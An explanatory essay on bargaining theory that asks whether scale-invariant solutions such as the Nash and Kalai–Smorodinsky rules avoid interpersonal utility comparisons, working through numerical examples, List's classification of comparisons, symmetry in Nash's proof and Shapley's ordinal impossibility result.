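# Do scale-invariant bargaining solutions avoid comparing people's utilities?

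## Bargaining problems, utility scales and kinds of comparison

Bargaining theory studies how two or more parties divide the benefits of an agreement that each can refuse, such as a wage settled between an employer and a union or a tariff settled between two states. Many possible agreements would leave everyone better off than no agreement, but the parties want different ones. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that selects the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains in utility, a number that stands for how strongly a party wants an outcome. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published a rival rule in 1975, under which every party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Economists call both rules scale invariant because changing the units used to measure any party's utility doesn't change the agreement either rule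 selects.

Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green write in their graduate microeconomics textbook that a solution with this property uses cardinal information on preferences (roughly, how far apart the options lie for a party, and not only their order) but "does not in any way involve interpersonal comparisons of utilities". An interpersonal comparison is a judgment that relates one party's utility levels, gains or zero point to another's. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay on how economists teach this material, quotes the textbook's sentence and disputes it. If the textbook is right, an arbitrator can divide a surplus without judging who gains more or who is worse off, and economics can get quite far without such judgments.

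The textbook makes its remark when defining independence from units, before it singles out any particular solution. So if the argument works for the Nash solution, it also works for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Whether it works depends on what the utility numbers mean and on what counts as a comparison.

### Utility from choices among lotteries

The numbers in bargaining theory are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent a party's choices among lotteries. They are named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Nash explains them with the example of a Mr. Smith, who may receive a Buick or a Cadillac. We can add a third possibility, that he gets no car, and suppose that he likes the Cadillac best and no car least. He then chooses between the Buick for certain and a lottery that yields the Cadillac with probability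 p and no car otherwise. He takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the Buick when p is close to 0. At some value in between, say p = 0.7, he is indifferent. If we assign a utility of 0 to no car and 1 to the Cadillac, the Buick's utility is 0.7, because the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

Nash lists the assumptions that make this possible. Smith can rank any two prospects, and his rankings are transitive. A lottery between two equally good prospects is as good as either. If he prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. If two prospects are equally good, he does not mind if one replaces the other inside a larger lottery. Under these assumptions, some utility function u reproduces his choices, and so does every function au + b with a > 0.

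That last clause is why the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If we had written 20 instead of 0 for no car and 120 instead of 1 for the Cadillac, the Buick would have received 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 90, and the scale would have implied the same choices among lotteries. The step from no car to the Buick would still be 70% of the step from no car to the Cadillac. So we can compare the sizes of two steps for Smith, but we cannot conclude from a 90 for Smith and a 60 for Jones that Smith is better off, because Jones's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

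The 0.7 describes the risks Smith will accept. The construction does not show whether it also measures how much good a Buick does him.

### The bargaining problem and four solutions

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains the standard model using a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the candidate's tariff on imports from the Union. Each possible tariff gives each side some utility, and so does a breakdown of the talks. The model represents the negotiation as a pair (S, d). S is the feasible set, which contains all combinations of utilities that the parties can reach by agreement, and d is the disagreement point, or fallback, which gives their utilities if they do not agree. The model also assumes welfarism, which means that two negotiations with the same S and d count as the same problem, whatever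 the parties are negotiating about.

The usual conditions are that S is closed and bounded, that it contains d, and that it contains at least one point better than d for everybody. S is also convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it, because people can agree to lotteries. For example, a couple who cannot agree between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, which gives each of them the average of their own utilities from the two outings, a point halfway along the line.

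A bargaining solution is a rule that assigns one point of S to every problem (S, d). At a point x in S, party i's utility is xᵢ, and its fallback utility is dᵢ. The highest utility party i can reach at any feasible point that leaves nobody below their fallback is aᵢ. The point a, with coordinates aᵢ, is called the ideal point. It normally lies outside S because the parties cannot all have their best outcome at once.

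| Solution | What it maximizes | Over which points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | the product (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)…(xₙ − dₙ) | x in S with every xᵢ ≥ dᵢ |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the smallest of the fractions (xᵢ − dᵢ)/(aᵢ − dᵢ) | x in S with every xᵢ ≥ dᵢ |
| Egalitarian | the smallest of the gains xᵢ − dᵢ | x in S with every xᵢ ≥ dᵢ |
| Utilitarian | the sum x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | all x in S |

Maximizing the smallest fraction or the smallest gain normally makes them all equal, so people usually describe the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as equalizing fractions and the egalitarian solution as equalizing gains. The utilitarian formula does not include d, so maximizing it can leave a party worse off than it would be without an agreement.

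The egalitarian solution comes from Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations: Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, it is not scale invariant. Kıbrıs observes that equalizing gains means treating payoffs as comparable between people, and so as more than representations of preferences. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two opposing views of utility at the core of the subject. In the first, which underlies the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, utilities are "meaningless numbers". In the second, which underlies the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, they have a concrete meaning such as willingness to pay.

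"Meaningless" is a little too strong, as the tariff negotiation shows. Let t be the tariff, between 0 and 1, and let a breakdown be worth 0 to both sides. The Union wants a low tariff and has utility 1 − t, while the candidate wants a high one and has utility t. Both scale-invariant solutions then give t = 1/2. Now suppose the candidate's utility is √t instead. It still prefers higher tariffs to lower ones, but it is now risk averse and values a certain tariff of 1/4 as much as a coin toss between 0 and 1. The Nash solution falls to t = 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.38. Doubling the Union's utility changes neither tariff. The solutions depend on the shape of each utility scale but not on its unit, and the textbook's phrase about cardinal information refers to this dependence on shape.

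A solution can be read as a prediction of what rational bargainers will agree on, or as a prescription that an arbitrator might hand down. Nash wrote of both "rational expectations of gain" and "fair bargains". The question of whether a solution compares people's utilities matters more for prescriptions. A prediction can be right or wrong without anyone judging whose welfare matters more, but an arbitrator who calls an outcome fair has to defend it to the party that preferred a different one, and might want to claim that the rule compares nobody's welfare with anybody else's.

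### Comparisons of levels, units and a shared zero

In an example from Nash, two boys, Bill and Jack, trade belongings. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and a table lists the utility of each item to each boy. In the Nash solution, Bill gives up everything but the box in return for the pen, the toy and the knife, which raises his utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. Nash notes that the utility functions are arbitrary, so these figures don't show that Bill gains more than twice as much as Jack. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by 3 would make his gain 15 without changing which goods are traded or what either boy would choose.

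To say exactly what goes wrong here one needs to separate several kinds of comparison. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes three:

- A comparison of levels has the form uᵢ(x) ≥ uⱼ(y). Person i in situation x is at least as well off as person j in situation y.
- A comparison of units gives the ratio of one person's gain or loss to another's: (uᵢ(x₁) − uᵢ(y₁)) / (uⱼ(x₂) − uⱼ(y₂)) = λ. "Bill gains 2.4 times as much as Jack" is of this kind.
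- A comparison with a shared zero states whether uᵢ(x) is above, at or below zero, where zero marks some significant line, for instance between pleasure and pain.

A statement that someone's utility is above or below a shared zero mentions only one person. List still counts it as interpersonal, because it lets us rank a person above zero ahead of a person below it.

His test for whether a kind of comparison is meaningful is invariance. Its statements must keep their truth value under every change to the numbers that leaves all the real information intact. The table gives his results for eight assumptions about what information the numbers contain. An "increasing" change preserves order but may stretch the scale unevenly.

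| Information in the numbers | Changes that lose nothing | Levels | Units | Shared zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order only | a separate increasing change for each person | no | no | no |
| Order and a shared zero | a separate increasing change for each person that keeps signs | no | no | yes |
| Cardinal, no comparability | aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ: own zero, own unit | no | no | no |
| Ratio scale, no comparability of levels or units | bᵢuᵢ: own unit | no | no | yes |
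| Order, comparable levels | one increasing change for everyone | yes | no | no |
| Cardinal, comparable units | aᵢ + buᵢ: own zero, common unit | no | yes | no |
| Cardinal, comparable levels and units | a + buᵢ: common zero, common unit | yes | yes | no |
| Ratio scale, comparable levels and units | buᵢ: common unit | yes | yes | yes |

(In this table aᵢ is any number added to a scale, not the ideal point, and every b is positive.)

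Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities belong in the row "cardinal, no comparability". Choosing bᵢ and bⱼ freely can turn Bill's ratio of 2.4 into any positive number. The utilitarian solution needs a common unit, since otherwise rescaling one party's utility could change which outcome has the largest sum. It doesn't need a common zero, because adding a constant to one party's utility changes every sum by the same amount. The egalitarian solution also needs a common unit, because it equalizes the parties' gains over the fallback. Despite its name, it doesn't need comparisons of levels, since two parties can gain equally while one remains far worse off.

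The Nash solution is harder to place. Nash finds it natural to assign zero to non-cooperation for both parties, which leaves only the units free. This resembles the ratio-scale row, where comparisons with a shared zero are meaningful. But the shared zero here is a choice of notation, and it does not show that the two fallbacks have anything morally important in common, since one party may be left comfortable and the other hungry.

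List's list omits one kind of statement that relates two people and keeps its truth value under every change in the "cardinal, no comparability" row. Smith's 0.7 was a ratio of two of his own utility differences, so no change of zero or unit affects it. If the corresponding figure for Jones is 0.4, then "the Buick takes Smith further from his worst outcome towards his best than it takes Jones" is true on every admissible scale. The Institute for New Economic Thinking essay bases its objection on statements like this, concluding "comparison it surely is". The Nash solution depends on whether the ratio of Jack's gain from two slices of cake to his gain from one is greater than the same ratio for Jill.

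The textbook and the essay may both be partly right. A scale-invariant solution cannot depend on a comparison of levels or units in List's sense, but it can depend on how one party's ratio relates to another's. It remains disputed whether relating these ratios amounts to comparing welfare or only attitudes to risk.

### Why Robbins and Arrow rejected comparisons

Robbins (1932), in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, gave economists a reason to avoid the comparisons that List defines by arguing that no evidence bears on them. If we disagree about what A prefers, we can ask A or watch him choose. But suppose that A has an income of £1,000 and B has £2,000, and we disagree about which of them gets more satisfaction from his income. Asking them would not settle the question, since each may claim to get more. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and neither can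 observe the other's mind. Similarly, if a visitor from another civilization told us that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could not show that he was wrong.

Robbins aimed this argument at the case for redistribution. Economists had reasoned that an extra pound means less to the rich than to the poor, so transfers from rich to poor raise total satisfaction. Robbins replied that diminishing returns within one person's life don't show how two people's satisfactions compare. He thought that general convenience or an appeal to ultimate values could still justify treating people as equally capable of satisfaction, but that science could not.

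Arrow went further than Nash in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, published in 1950, the same year as Nash's article. He assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics, so a ranking of the options describes a person's tastes completely. In his book the following year, which List quotes, he wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". This puts him in the "order only" row of the table, and he would have discarded the lottery information that Nash kept. Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking satisfies a short list of modest conditions, including that no one person dictates the result. List points out that the proof no longer applies once utilities are comparable between people.

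Both objections leave room for comparisons that rest on something other than observation, and List himself argues that a convention can settle such comparisons without being arbitrary. The objections could also apply to bargaining formulas, a possibility the textbook does not mention. Robbins objected to treating conventions as science. If a bargaining formula contains a convention about how one party's utility compares with another's, his objection applies to that formula as much as to an argument for progressive taxation.

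### An example with three agreements

Take two parties with fallback (0, 0) and three possible agreements. Party 1's utility comes first.

- A = (10, 0)
- C = (8, 6)
- B = (0, 10)

Each party's best outcome leaves the other no better off than its fallback. C is a compromise that brings party 1 somewhat closer to its own best outcome than it brings party 2 to its own. The parties can also agree on lotteries. An outcome is efficient if neither party can do better without the other doing worse, and the efficient outcomes are the points on the lines from A to C and from C to B.

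The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. On the line from A to C, party 1 gets 10 − u₂/3 when party 2 gets u₂, and the product u₂(10 − u₂/3) rises until u₂ = 6, at C. On the line from B to C, party 2 gets 10 − u₁/2 when party 1 gets u₁, and the product u₁(10 − u₁/2) rises until u₁ = 8, also at C. So the Nash solution is C for certain, with gains (8, 6) and a product of 8 × 6 = 48.

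The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the ideal point, which is (10, 10). C gives party 1 80% of its largest possible gain but party 2 only 60%. The solution equalizes these fractions, so it must lie between C and B. Both largest gains are 10, so the parties' utilities must be equal, and setting u = 10 − u/2 gives u = 20/3, or about 6.67. A lottery with probability 5/6 of C and 1/6 of B gives both parties this expected utility, since 5/6 × 8 and 5/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 10 both equal 20/3. Each party expects two thirds of its largest possible gain, but with probability 1/6 party 1 gets no more than its fallback.

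In these units the egalitarian solution is also (6.67, 6.67), and the utilitarian solution is also C, where the parties' utilities sum to 14, compared with 10 at A or B. This agreement with the scale-invariant solutions is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. Doubling party 1's utilities, for example, moves the egalitarian solution to an even lottery between C and B but leaves the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery unchanged.

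Moving from the Nash solution to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, party 1 loses about 1.33 and party 2 gains about 0.67. If their units were comparable, party 1 could object that it loses twice what party 2 gains, and party 2 could answer that it had gained less than party 1 at C. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities support neither argument. The arbitrator still has to choose between C and the lottery, and either choice determines how much of party 1's gain to give up to increase party 2's.

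## What scale invariance guarantees and what symmetry adds

To see why both solutions are scale invariant, suppose we change the unit and zero of every party's utility scale, so that party i's utility xᵢ becomes bᵢxᵢ + cᵢ, with bᵢ > 0, and its fallback dᵢ becomes bᵢdᵢ + cᵢ. Subtracting the fallback cancels cᵢ, so the party's gain changes from xᵢ − dᵢ to bᵢ(xᵢ − dᵢ). The change therefore multiplies all of the party's gains by the same number, bᵢ.

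Changing the utility scales multiplies the Nash product of the gains by b₁b₂…bₙ. This factor is the same for every agreement, so the same agreement still has the largest product. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party's best feasible utility aᵢ becomes bᵢaᵢ + cᵢ, because the same agreement is still best for it. The numerator and denominator of (xᵢ − dᵢ)/(aᵢ − dᵢ) are then both multiplied by bᵢ, so the fraction doesn't change. The egalitarian solution does depend on the units, because two gains that were equal before the change are unequal after it unless b₁ = b₂.

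Freixas, Hoerl and Zwicker (2023), in *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index*, describe the same fact geometrically. They put the fallback at the origin of a graph and draw rectangles inside the feasible set with one corner there. The opposite corner of the largest rectangle is the Nash solution. Stretching one axis multiplies every rectangle's area by the same factor, so the largest one stays the largest. The egalitarian solution is the opposite corner of the largest square, which stops being a square when one axis is stretched. They apply this to the h-index, the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Finding the h-index amounts to fitting a square under a graph of citations, which equates one paper with one citation, so they use a rectangle instead.

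### Multiplying one party's utilities by ten

If we multiply party 2's utilities by 10 in the example with three agreements, the agreements become A = (10, 0), C = (8, 60) and B = (0, 100), and the fallback stays at (0, 0).

| Solution | Outcome in the original units | Outcome after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | C | C |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | C with probability 5/6, B with probability 1/6 | the same lottery |
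| Egalitarian | C with probability 5/6, B with probability 1/6 | A with probability 26/31 (about 84%), C with probability 5/31 (about 16%) |
| Utilitarian | C | B |

The Nash product at C rises from 48 to 480, which is still the maximum. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery gives party 1 an expected 6.67 out of 10 and party 2 an expected 66.7 out of 100, so both still get two thirds.

On the line from A to C, party 1 loses 1 unit for every 30 that party 2 gains, so the egalitarian solution satisfies u = 10 − u/30, which gives each party about 9.68. Party 2's 9.68 new units are worth less than one old unit, down from 6.67 old units before. It does much worse because its small gains now count as large ones under the egalitarian solution. The utilitarian solution shifts in party 2's favor instead. The sums at A, C and B are now 10, 68 and 100, so the solution is B, where party 2 gets everything it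 wants.

If party 2 has only changed its notation, these shifts are mistakes, and the two scale-invariant solutions avoid them. Freixas and colleagues say this is the point of the axiom. In their example, changing the unit in which Piotr measures or reports his utility doesn't affect what Sarah gets. So he can't improve his position by scaling up all his numbers by the same factor.

But the same arithmetic also describes replacing party 2 with someone who has the same attitude to risk but cares ten times as much about everything at stake. Rachmilevitch suggests reading scale invariance this way, with each bargaining problem having its own set of bargainers and utility measuring their willingness to pay, which is comparable between them. For an efficient solution, scale invariance then means that your share of a pie doesn't depend on how intensely your opponent wants it. He calls this a principle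 of justice, because it stops you from taking advantage of a partner whose willingness to pay is low. In his version about risk, each party might lose its share after the bargain, and your payoff should not depend on the other party's chance of losing theirs.

On the usual reading, scale invariance is a modest axiom because it only requires an arbitrator to ignore the arbitrary choice of utility units. Rachmilevitch reads it as requiring the arbitrator to disregard a real difference between people. The formula is the same on both readings, so calculating with it can't show which of these an arbitrator is doing.

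### Three meanings of "no comparison"

The textbook claim that a scale-invariant solution involves no interpersonal comparisons could mean any of the following:

- **Input.** An arbitrator can apply the rule without first knowing how one party's utility relates to another's.
- **Procedure.** No step in applying the rule relates one party's utility to another's.
- **Result.** Choosing the outcome that the rule selects does not express a judgment about whose gains matter more.

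The proof of invariance shows that scale-invariant solutions don't need comparisons of people's utilities as an input. The choice of units makes no difference to the outcome, so an arbitrator doesn't need to know which units are comparable. This is an advantage over the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, which give the wrong answer, by their own standards, when someone supplies the wrong units.

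Scale invariance doesn't show that a procedure avoids comparing people's utilities, as another scale-invariant rule illustrates. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, studies the relative utilitarian solution, which rescales each party's utility so that its fallback is 0 and its best outcome is 1, and then maximizes the sum. In our example the rescaled sums are 1 at A, 1 at B and 1.4 at C, so the rule selects C. The tenfold change leaves these sums the same. The rule needs no comparison as input and passes the same invariance test as the Nash solution. Yet it adds one party's rescaled utility to the other's, and so counts a move from fallback to best outcome as equally valuable for both.

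The procedures of the two main solutions also relate the parties' utility numbers, though less openly. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum possible gains. When two parties split a cake and their utilities vary smoothly with their shares, the Nash solution is the split at which a small transfer raises one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. The Institute for New Economic Thinking essay bases its charge of hidden comparison on this equality. One can answer that a percentage of someone's own gain isn't a measure of welfare, but that answer depends on a view about what the numbers mean, which scale invariance doesn't supply.

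An arbitrator who recommends C over the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery as the fairer outcome has to think that party 1's gain makes up for party 2's loss, even though the recommendation would be the same if their utilities were measured in other units.

### Scale-invariant rules that favour one party

Scale invariance also doesn't guarantee that a rule treats the parties equally. A dictatorship that always selects party 1's best feasible outcome is scale invariant, because changing the units doesn't change which outcome party 1 likes best. In the example, it selects A, where party 1 gets 10 and party 2 gets nothing beyond its fallback.

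Less extreme rules come from giving the parties unequal weights in the Nash product. Choose a number α between 0 and 1 and maximize

(x₁ − d₁)^α × (x₂ − d₂)^(1−α).

A change of units multiplies this expression by b₁^α × b₂^(1−α). This factor is again the same for every agreement, so every such rule is scale invariant. The ordinary Nash solution has α = 1/2. In the example, any α from 0.4 to 0.8 still selects C. With α = 0.9, the rule selects an even lottery between A and C, which gives the parties 9 and 3. With α = 0.2, it selects an even lottery between C and B, which gives them 4 and 8. As α approaches 1, the outcome approaches A, the dictator's choice.

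Economists usually interpret the weights as bargaining power. Peitler notes that applied work often uses weighted versions for negotiations such as those between hospitals and insurers. The weights can also stand for numbers of people. If party 1 consists of two people with identical utilities and party 2 of one, the ordinary three-person Nash product is party 1's gain squared times party 2's gain, and maximizing it is the same as setting α = 2/3. Scale invariance permits counting either parties or people, so somebody has to choose.

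### Symmetry in Nash's proof

Symmetry, the requirement that parties in interchangeable positions get equal utilities, excludes dictatorship and unequal weights. Nash combined it with two other conditions, efficiency and what is now called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires that if the parties would choose a certain agreement from a set of options, they still choose it when other options are removed. Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other options, since they weren't going to choose them anyway.

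He didn't list scale invariance as a separate condition. He took the graph of a bargaining problem to be determined only up to changes of scale, so invariance is part of what he means by a problem. From these conditions he proved that the solution must be the point with the largest product. His proof works as follows for the example:

1. Rescale the utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). This means dividing party 1's utilities by 8 and party 2's by 6. C becomes (1, 1), A becomes (1.25, 0) and B becomes (0, 1.67).
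2. Enclose the feasible set in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It fits, because no feasible point has coordinates that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could move a short way from (1, 1) towards it, and their product would rise above 1, although 1 is the maximum.
3. Apply symmetry to the triangle. Swapping the parties leaves the triangle as it was, so they must get equal utilities, and the only efficient point with equal utilities is (1, 1).
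4. Shrink the triangle back to the feasible set. The point (1, 1) is still available, so by independence it is still the solution. Undoing the rescaling turns it back into C.

(Nash used a large square with one side along the line through (2, 0) and (0, 2). A triangle is enough here because no feasible point leaves anyone below the fallback.)

Symmetry applies only at step 3, after the rescaling. In the original units, the triangle's corners are at (0, 0), (16, 0) and (0, 12), and party 1 appears to have more to gain than party 2. If these units were comparable, the parties' positions would not be interchangeable, and symmetry would imply nothing about what they should get. The egalitarian solution also satisfies symmetry. In this triangle it gives each party about 6.86, which is 43% of party 1's best outcome and 57% of party 2's. The Nash solution gives them 8 and 6, which is half of each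 party's best outcome.

Nash could apply symmetry here because he counted a feasible set as symmetric if some choice of utility scales makes it so. Dividing the parties' utilities by 16 and 12 does that for this triangle, and a similar division would do it for a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1000, 0) and (0, 1). Symmetry and scale invariance together therefore give each party half of its best outcome in all such problems. Neither condition guarantees this alone. A weighted Nash solution is scale invariant but might give party 1 nine tenths of its best outcome. The egalitarian solution is symmetric, but its shares depend on the units and can be very unequal.

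The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on the same combination. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) prove that four axioms determine it for two parties. Peitler points out that they keep efficiency, scale invariance and symmetry from Nash, and replace independence with monotonicity, a condition on how the outcome responds when the feasible set grows. In a triangle, their solution gives each party half, as Nash's does.

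Nash described symmetry as expressing "equality of bargaining skill". That is a reasonable simplification for predicting what bargainers will do, and if it is false, we can use a weighted solution instead. An arbitrator can't justify an award that way, because bargaining skill isn't what makes the parties' claims equal. The arbitrator has to make a moral assumption about how the parties compare, namely that they have equal claims whenever some rescaling of their utilities makes their positions interchangeable.

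### One item and two claimants

Peitler gives the simplest case of this kind, in which an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Suppose the item is a single dose of antivenom. A hiker with a snake bite will die without it, and a collector would enjoy having the bottle on his shelf. If they don't agree, neither gets it.

Let the dose be worth v₁ to the hiker and v₂ to the collector, measured from the fallback, and let p be the probability that the hiker gets it. Their expected gains are pv₁ and (1 − p)v₂. The Nash product is p(1 − p)v₁v₂, which is largest at p = 1/2 whatever v₁ and v₂ are. The Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions are p and 1 − p, which are equal at p = 1/2. Under both solutions, therefore, a fair coin toss decides who gets the dose, even though the hiker's life depends on it.

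This result arises even when the utilities are measured correctly. With only two outcomes, getting the dose or not, a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale records only which one a person prefers. The hiker's utilities are 0 and 1, and so are the collector's. Evidence that the hiker has more at stake would have to come from other choices, such as what he would risk or give up to get the dose, and the bargaining problem doesn't include those options. This restriction follows from the model's welfarism, which de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, contrasts with the practice in most other branches of economics. When he restates Nash's axioms in terms of the goods that people bargain over, he can recover Nash's result only by adding the condition that preferences over unfeasible alternatives make no difference. In this case, that condition excludes most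 of the information an arbitrator would want.

Some bargains involve more than a single good. Suppose the hiker and the collector can also exchange money. The hiker would pay up to £10,000 for the dose and the collector up to £100, and both value money in proportion to its amount. Nash shows that such bargainers end up with the same money profit. The hiker gets the dose for certain and pays the collector £5,000, fifty times what the collector would have paid for it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same answer. The hiker survives because he can pay the collector for the dose, and a rich man who wanted it on a whim could have made the same deal. If neither of them has any money, the solution is again to toss a coin for the dose.

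One can defend the coin toss as impartial. If the arbitrator has no evidence about what is at stake for each person, the two differ only in name, and the arbitrator has no reason to give either a better chance. This is a good argument when the arbitrator really is ignorant. The coin toss also has a practical advantage when people could easily lie about their needs, because a rule that rewards high stakes would encourage both claimants to say they were dying.

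But the solutions would toss a coin even if a doctor had examined the hiker, because the doctor's findings could at most rescale the feasible set, and both solutions ignore rescaling. So the defence from ignorance justifies the coin only for an arbitrator who would stop using the rule once evidence arrived. A follower of Robbins might reply that the doctor's findings concern the hiker's body, and that no evidence could ever show his loss to be greater than the collector's. But then the arbitrator has no evidence that their losses are equal either. A weighted solution with α = 0.9 uses the same information, is just as invariant, and gives the hiker a 90% chance. Anyone who prefers 50% to 90% on grounds of fairness is relying on symmetry, and has to defend treating the two claims as equal.

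Rachmilevitch's principle of justice offers a defence that holds even when we know how intense people's preferences are, because it treats intensity as irrelevant. The principle is attractive when two friends share a cake and one happens to be keener on cake. It is much harder to accept in the antivenom case, apparently because it requires us to ignore how much the hiker needs the dose.

Peitler objects to the coin for another reason. An arbitrator whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms values a coin toss at the average of the values of its two outcomes, which can't exceed both. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions require the arbitrator to strictly prefer the coin to both direct awards, but such an arbitrator could at most be indifferent between the coin and a direct award. Peitler thinks the coin appeals to us for reasons the model leaves out. People may like being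 part of a public draw, a coin is an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a favourite. To remove the first reason, he asks us to imagine a coin tossed in secret. For Peitler, fairness means giving everyone equal consideration, which doesn't have to produce equal expected outcomes. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases.

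His objection doesn't help the hiker, however. Under the relative utilitarian solution that Peitler favours, the rescaled utilities are p and 1 − p, which add up to 1 for every p. The rule therefore ranks saving the hiker, pleasing the collector and tossing a coin equally. It also ignores the stakes, because it is scale invariant too.

Allowing comparisons is not enough either. Suppose we knew that the dose was worth 1,000 to the hiker and 1 to the collector in comparable units. The utilitarian solution would give it to the hiker. The egalitarian solution would equalize their expected gains by setting 1000p = 1 − p, which gives the hiker one chance in 1,001 of getting the dose. That is worse than tossing a coin, because the hiker would almost always die. An arbitrator who knows the stakes therefore also needs a view about what the comparison is for.

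### Why rankings alone are not enough

If an arbitrary unit should not affect the outcome, one might want to remove the lottery information as well, so that the solution depends only on how each party ranks the options. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, calls this stronger requirement ordinal invariance. The outcome must stay the same under any change to a party's utilities that preserves their order. The Nash solution violates this requirement, as the tariff example showed when the candidate's utility changed from t to √t.

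Lloyd Shapley proved that with two parties the stronger requirement leaves no acceptable rule. Safra and Samet sketch his argument in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, and we can work through a version of it using the triangle from the coin toss. The fallback is (0, 0), and the efficient outcomes are the points where u₁ + u₂ = 1. We replace party 1's utility u₁ with u₁², and party 2's utility u₂ with 2u₂ − u₂². Both changes preserve order between 0 and 1, and together they map the efficient line onto itself. For example, (1/2, 1/2) moves to (1/4, 3/4), which is on the same line.

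So the problem looks exactly the same after the change, and the rule must select the same point. But ordinal invariance requires the selected point to move along with the utilities. The rule can satisfy both demands only by selecting a point that the change leaves where it was. That requires u₁ = u₁² and u₂ = 2u₂ − u₂², so each utility must be 0 or 1. Four points remain:

- (0, 0), where the parties fail to agree;
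- (1, 0), where party 1 gets everything;
- (0, 1), where party 2 gets everything;
- (1, 1), the ideal point, which isn't feasible.

If two people divide a cake and each only wants more of it, their rankings identify getting none as the worst outcome and getting all of it as the best, but they don't single out any share in between. A rule that uses only rankings therefore has no basis for choosing an equal split over one that gives a quarter to one person and the rest to the other.

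With three parties, a rule can be ordinal, efficient and symmetric. Shapley found one, and Safra and Samet extend it to larger groups. Suppose three people share a cake and get nothing if they don't agree. The rule starts from (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which isn't feasible but becomes feasible and efficient if any one share drops to zero. The next point is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which becomes efficient if any one share rises to 1/2. Later points, found the same way, approach (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The trade-offs between different pairs provide reference points that two parties on their own don't have. According to Kıbrıs, even this rule satisfies only a weaker form of Nash's independence condition.

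Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, thought it realistic that a theory of bargaining should need more than rankings. He argued that bargaining tests how badly each side wants something, and so makes differences in utility comparable between people. In the summary of the paper's 1988 reprint, he calls interpersonal comparison a derivative concept with an important, "if sometimes hidden", role in theories of bargaining. These claims go further than his proof, which shows only that a two-party rule needs information beyond rankings. Attitudes to risk could supply that information without measuring how badly anyone wants anything.

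## The exchange rate implied by the Nash solution

We can check Shapley's claim about hidden comparisons directly for the Nash solution, because its formula fixes how much one party has to gain to make up for a loss to the other. Write gᵢ = xᵢ − dᵢ for party i's gain over its fallback. The Nash solution maximizes g₁g₂. Since a logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises, the same agreement also maximizes

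ln g₁ + ln g₂.

This is a sum, like the one in the utilitarian solution, but it adds the logarithms of the gains instead of the utilities themselves. A small change dg₁ in party 1's gain changes ln g₁ by dg₁/g₁, which is the change as a fraction of the gain. If the efficient agreements form a smooth curve, a small move along the curve leaves the sum unchanged at the maximum:

dg₁/g₁ + dg₂/g₂ = 0.

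Under the Nash solution, a 1% rise in one party's gain offsets a 1% fall in the other's. For large changes, a doubling offsets a halving. No rise can offset a fall to zero, so the solution never leaves a party at its fallback when some agreement is better for both.

In the example with three agreements, the gains at C are 8 for party 1 and 6 for party 2. One percent of each gain is 0.08 units for party 1 and 0.06 units for party 2, so one unit for party 2 offsets 8/6, or about 1.33, units for party 1. The percentages don't balance exactly because C is a corner, but a move in either direction loses more than it gains. Moving towards A lowers party 2's gain by 4% for every 1% it adds to party 1's, and moving towards B lowers party 1's gain by 1.5% for every 1% it adds to party 2's.

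The logarithms also show how a scale-invariant rule can contain an exchange rate. Multiplying party 1's utilities by b adds the constant ln b to ln g₁, which doesn't change the difference between any two values of ln g₁. In List's table, such numbers belong in the row "own zero, common unit", where comparisons of units are meaningful. We can therefore say that party 1's gain rose by a larger percentage than party 2's without depending on the choice of scales, although we can't say that party 1 gained more than party 2.

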